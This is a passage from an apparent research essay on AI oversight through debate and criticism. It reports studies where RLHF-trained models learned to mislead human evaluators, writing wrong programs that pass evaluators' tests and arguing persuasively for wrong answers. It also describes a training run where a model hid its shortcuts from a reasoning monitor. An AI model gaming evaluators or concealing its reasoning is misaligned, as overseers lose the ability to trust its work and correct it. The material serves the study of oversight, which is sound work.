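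Several replies supported his doubts about peer review. One commenter had watched colleagues become less honest in academic science. They never wrote anything literally false, but they often left out awkward details or oversold their results. The commenter thought science works mostly because it selects unusually honest people. Another, with 23 years in research, agreed that the process was corrupting and that the people tended to be good. If they are right, an AI version of peer review would copy the process without the people who make it tolerable. Bowman had a similar fear when he declined to assume that a language model has good aims.

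Another commenter asked how these mechanisms could help with philosophy. Philosophical questions have no clear outcomes that markets could use to settle bets. Without peer review, the only remaining option is good faith, but developers do not yet have an AI that is both trustworthy and good at philosophy. The commenter also worried that future systems might seem good at philosophy to most people without being so.

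Someone who had spent a year working on AI markets for mathematics thought that peer review and markets were closely related and that both needed outcomes to keep them stable. If rewards never depend on the facts, AI agents can agree on a consistent but false picture and reward one another for supporting it. Letting experiments settle even a small share of the points should prevent this, though the commenter had not yet tested the idea even on artificial data. The ten random checks in the constructed example serve the same purpose, because the proposer and critic can't control what a direct check will find, even though they might always agree that the four unseen cases are sound.

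Hubinger argues against debate by analogy, but the analogy only partly holds. A critic in debate is rewarded for finding flaws and can be given access to the data, whereas a journal reviewer seldom gains anything by finding a flaw and may never see the analyses that the author tried and dropped. Kenton and colleagues also used a critic to improve a proposer, with a reward that used no answer key. The replication crisis is therefore stronger evidence against judging work by its finished write-up than against adding an opponent. But Hubinger's main worry still applies, because the judge also determines the opponent's reward.

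### When pressure improves appearances

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured what happened when they used RLHF, without a critic, to train small models of about seven billion parameters to win approval. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually uses a reward model like the one that trained CriticGPT.

Their programming task is close to the constructed example. In a pilot study, people checked programs mostly by writing simple tests, averaging 2.4 per program. The researchers therefore rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest of the benchmark's roughly 34 tests for each problem. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that passed every test the human evaluators devised. Its programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

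The other task used QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that early debate studies had also used. The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two rewards, one based on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot responses.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Rise in wrong answers that people accepted |
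|---|---|---|
| Passages, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 24.1 points |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 23.5 points |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 18.3 points |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a different mix of questions doesn't explain the rise. The evaluators had only three minutes for a passage question and ten for a program, and people with more time might have been harder to persuade. The models are also far weaker than today's, which may be better at both persuasion and the tasks.

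Google reported a more recent case in October 2026, when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. A penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effects in a small training run that was not part of any released model. Over that run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

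If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts the model took at the start, it took 126 at the end, and the number it left unmentioned rose from 11 to 46. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement. In a comparable run where the training reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused it to mention them less often. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this result as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

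The effect may be smaller in other models. Cheng (2026) noted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini models have generally been better than OpenAI's at controlling what they write in their reasoning when instructed to. A model with less control might be less able to omit its shortcuts.

A critic in a conjecture and counterexample dialogue could create the same pressure. If it reads the proposer's private reasoning and turns every doubt into a successful objection, the proposer has an incentive to stop writing its doubts down. Kenton and colleagues' critic read only the finished solution, which avoids this pressure but deprives the critic of useful evidence. A developer could instead have a separate monitor read the reasoning, and use its findings only to decide whether the training is going wrong, not to set the reward.

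### The case for trusting what survives

Despite these limits, an overseer without an answer key has no better method than repeated criticism. The alternatives are to trust the proposer, rely on one's own reading, or accept nothing. Criticism from strong and varied critics is at least a test that false claims can fail, and many do.

The value of the test depends on how often a false claim would pass. If p is the chance that a claim is true before anyone attacks it, and m is the chance that a false claim escapes all the critics, then

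P(true, given that it survived) = p / (p + (1 − p)m).

Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of being true and, if false, fails in a single case. Suppose also that a critic has a 60% chance of finding that case and never defeats a true claim. If the claim survives one critic, the chance that it is true rises to 71%. If it survives three critics whose chances of finding the case are independent, the chance rises to 94%, but if all three share the same blind spot, it stays at 71%. Survival is therefore good evidence, and adding critics strengthens it when they have different blind spots.

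The formula applies to a claim that survives as first stated. A claim that survives only after six exclusions needs different treatment, because the counterexamples already found are evidence about how many remain. A developer can estimate the share of errors a critic misses by planting some and counting how many it finds. If it finds about 60% of them, six real counterexamples suggest that there were originally around ten and that four remain. A judge with this record would not accept the 94-case claim as true, but could reasonably say that it probably fails in about 4% of the cases it covers. That is good enough for many practical purposes, and far more than the judge could have said after reading the proof alone.

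The estimate will be too optimistic if planted errors are easier to find than a trained proposer's own mistakes. The developer can reduce this problem by having a different model plant the errors, using new errors as training proceeds, and directly checking a few of the claims that survive criticism.
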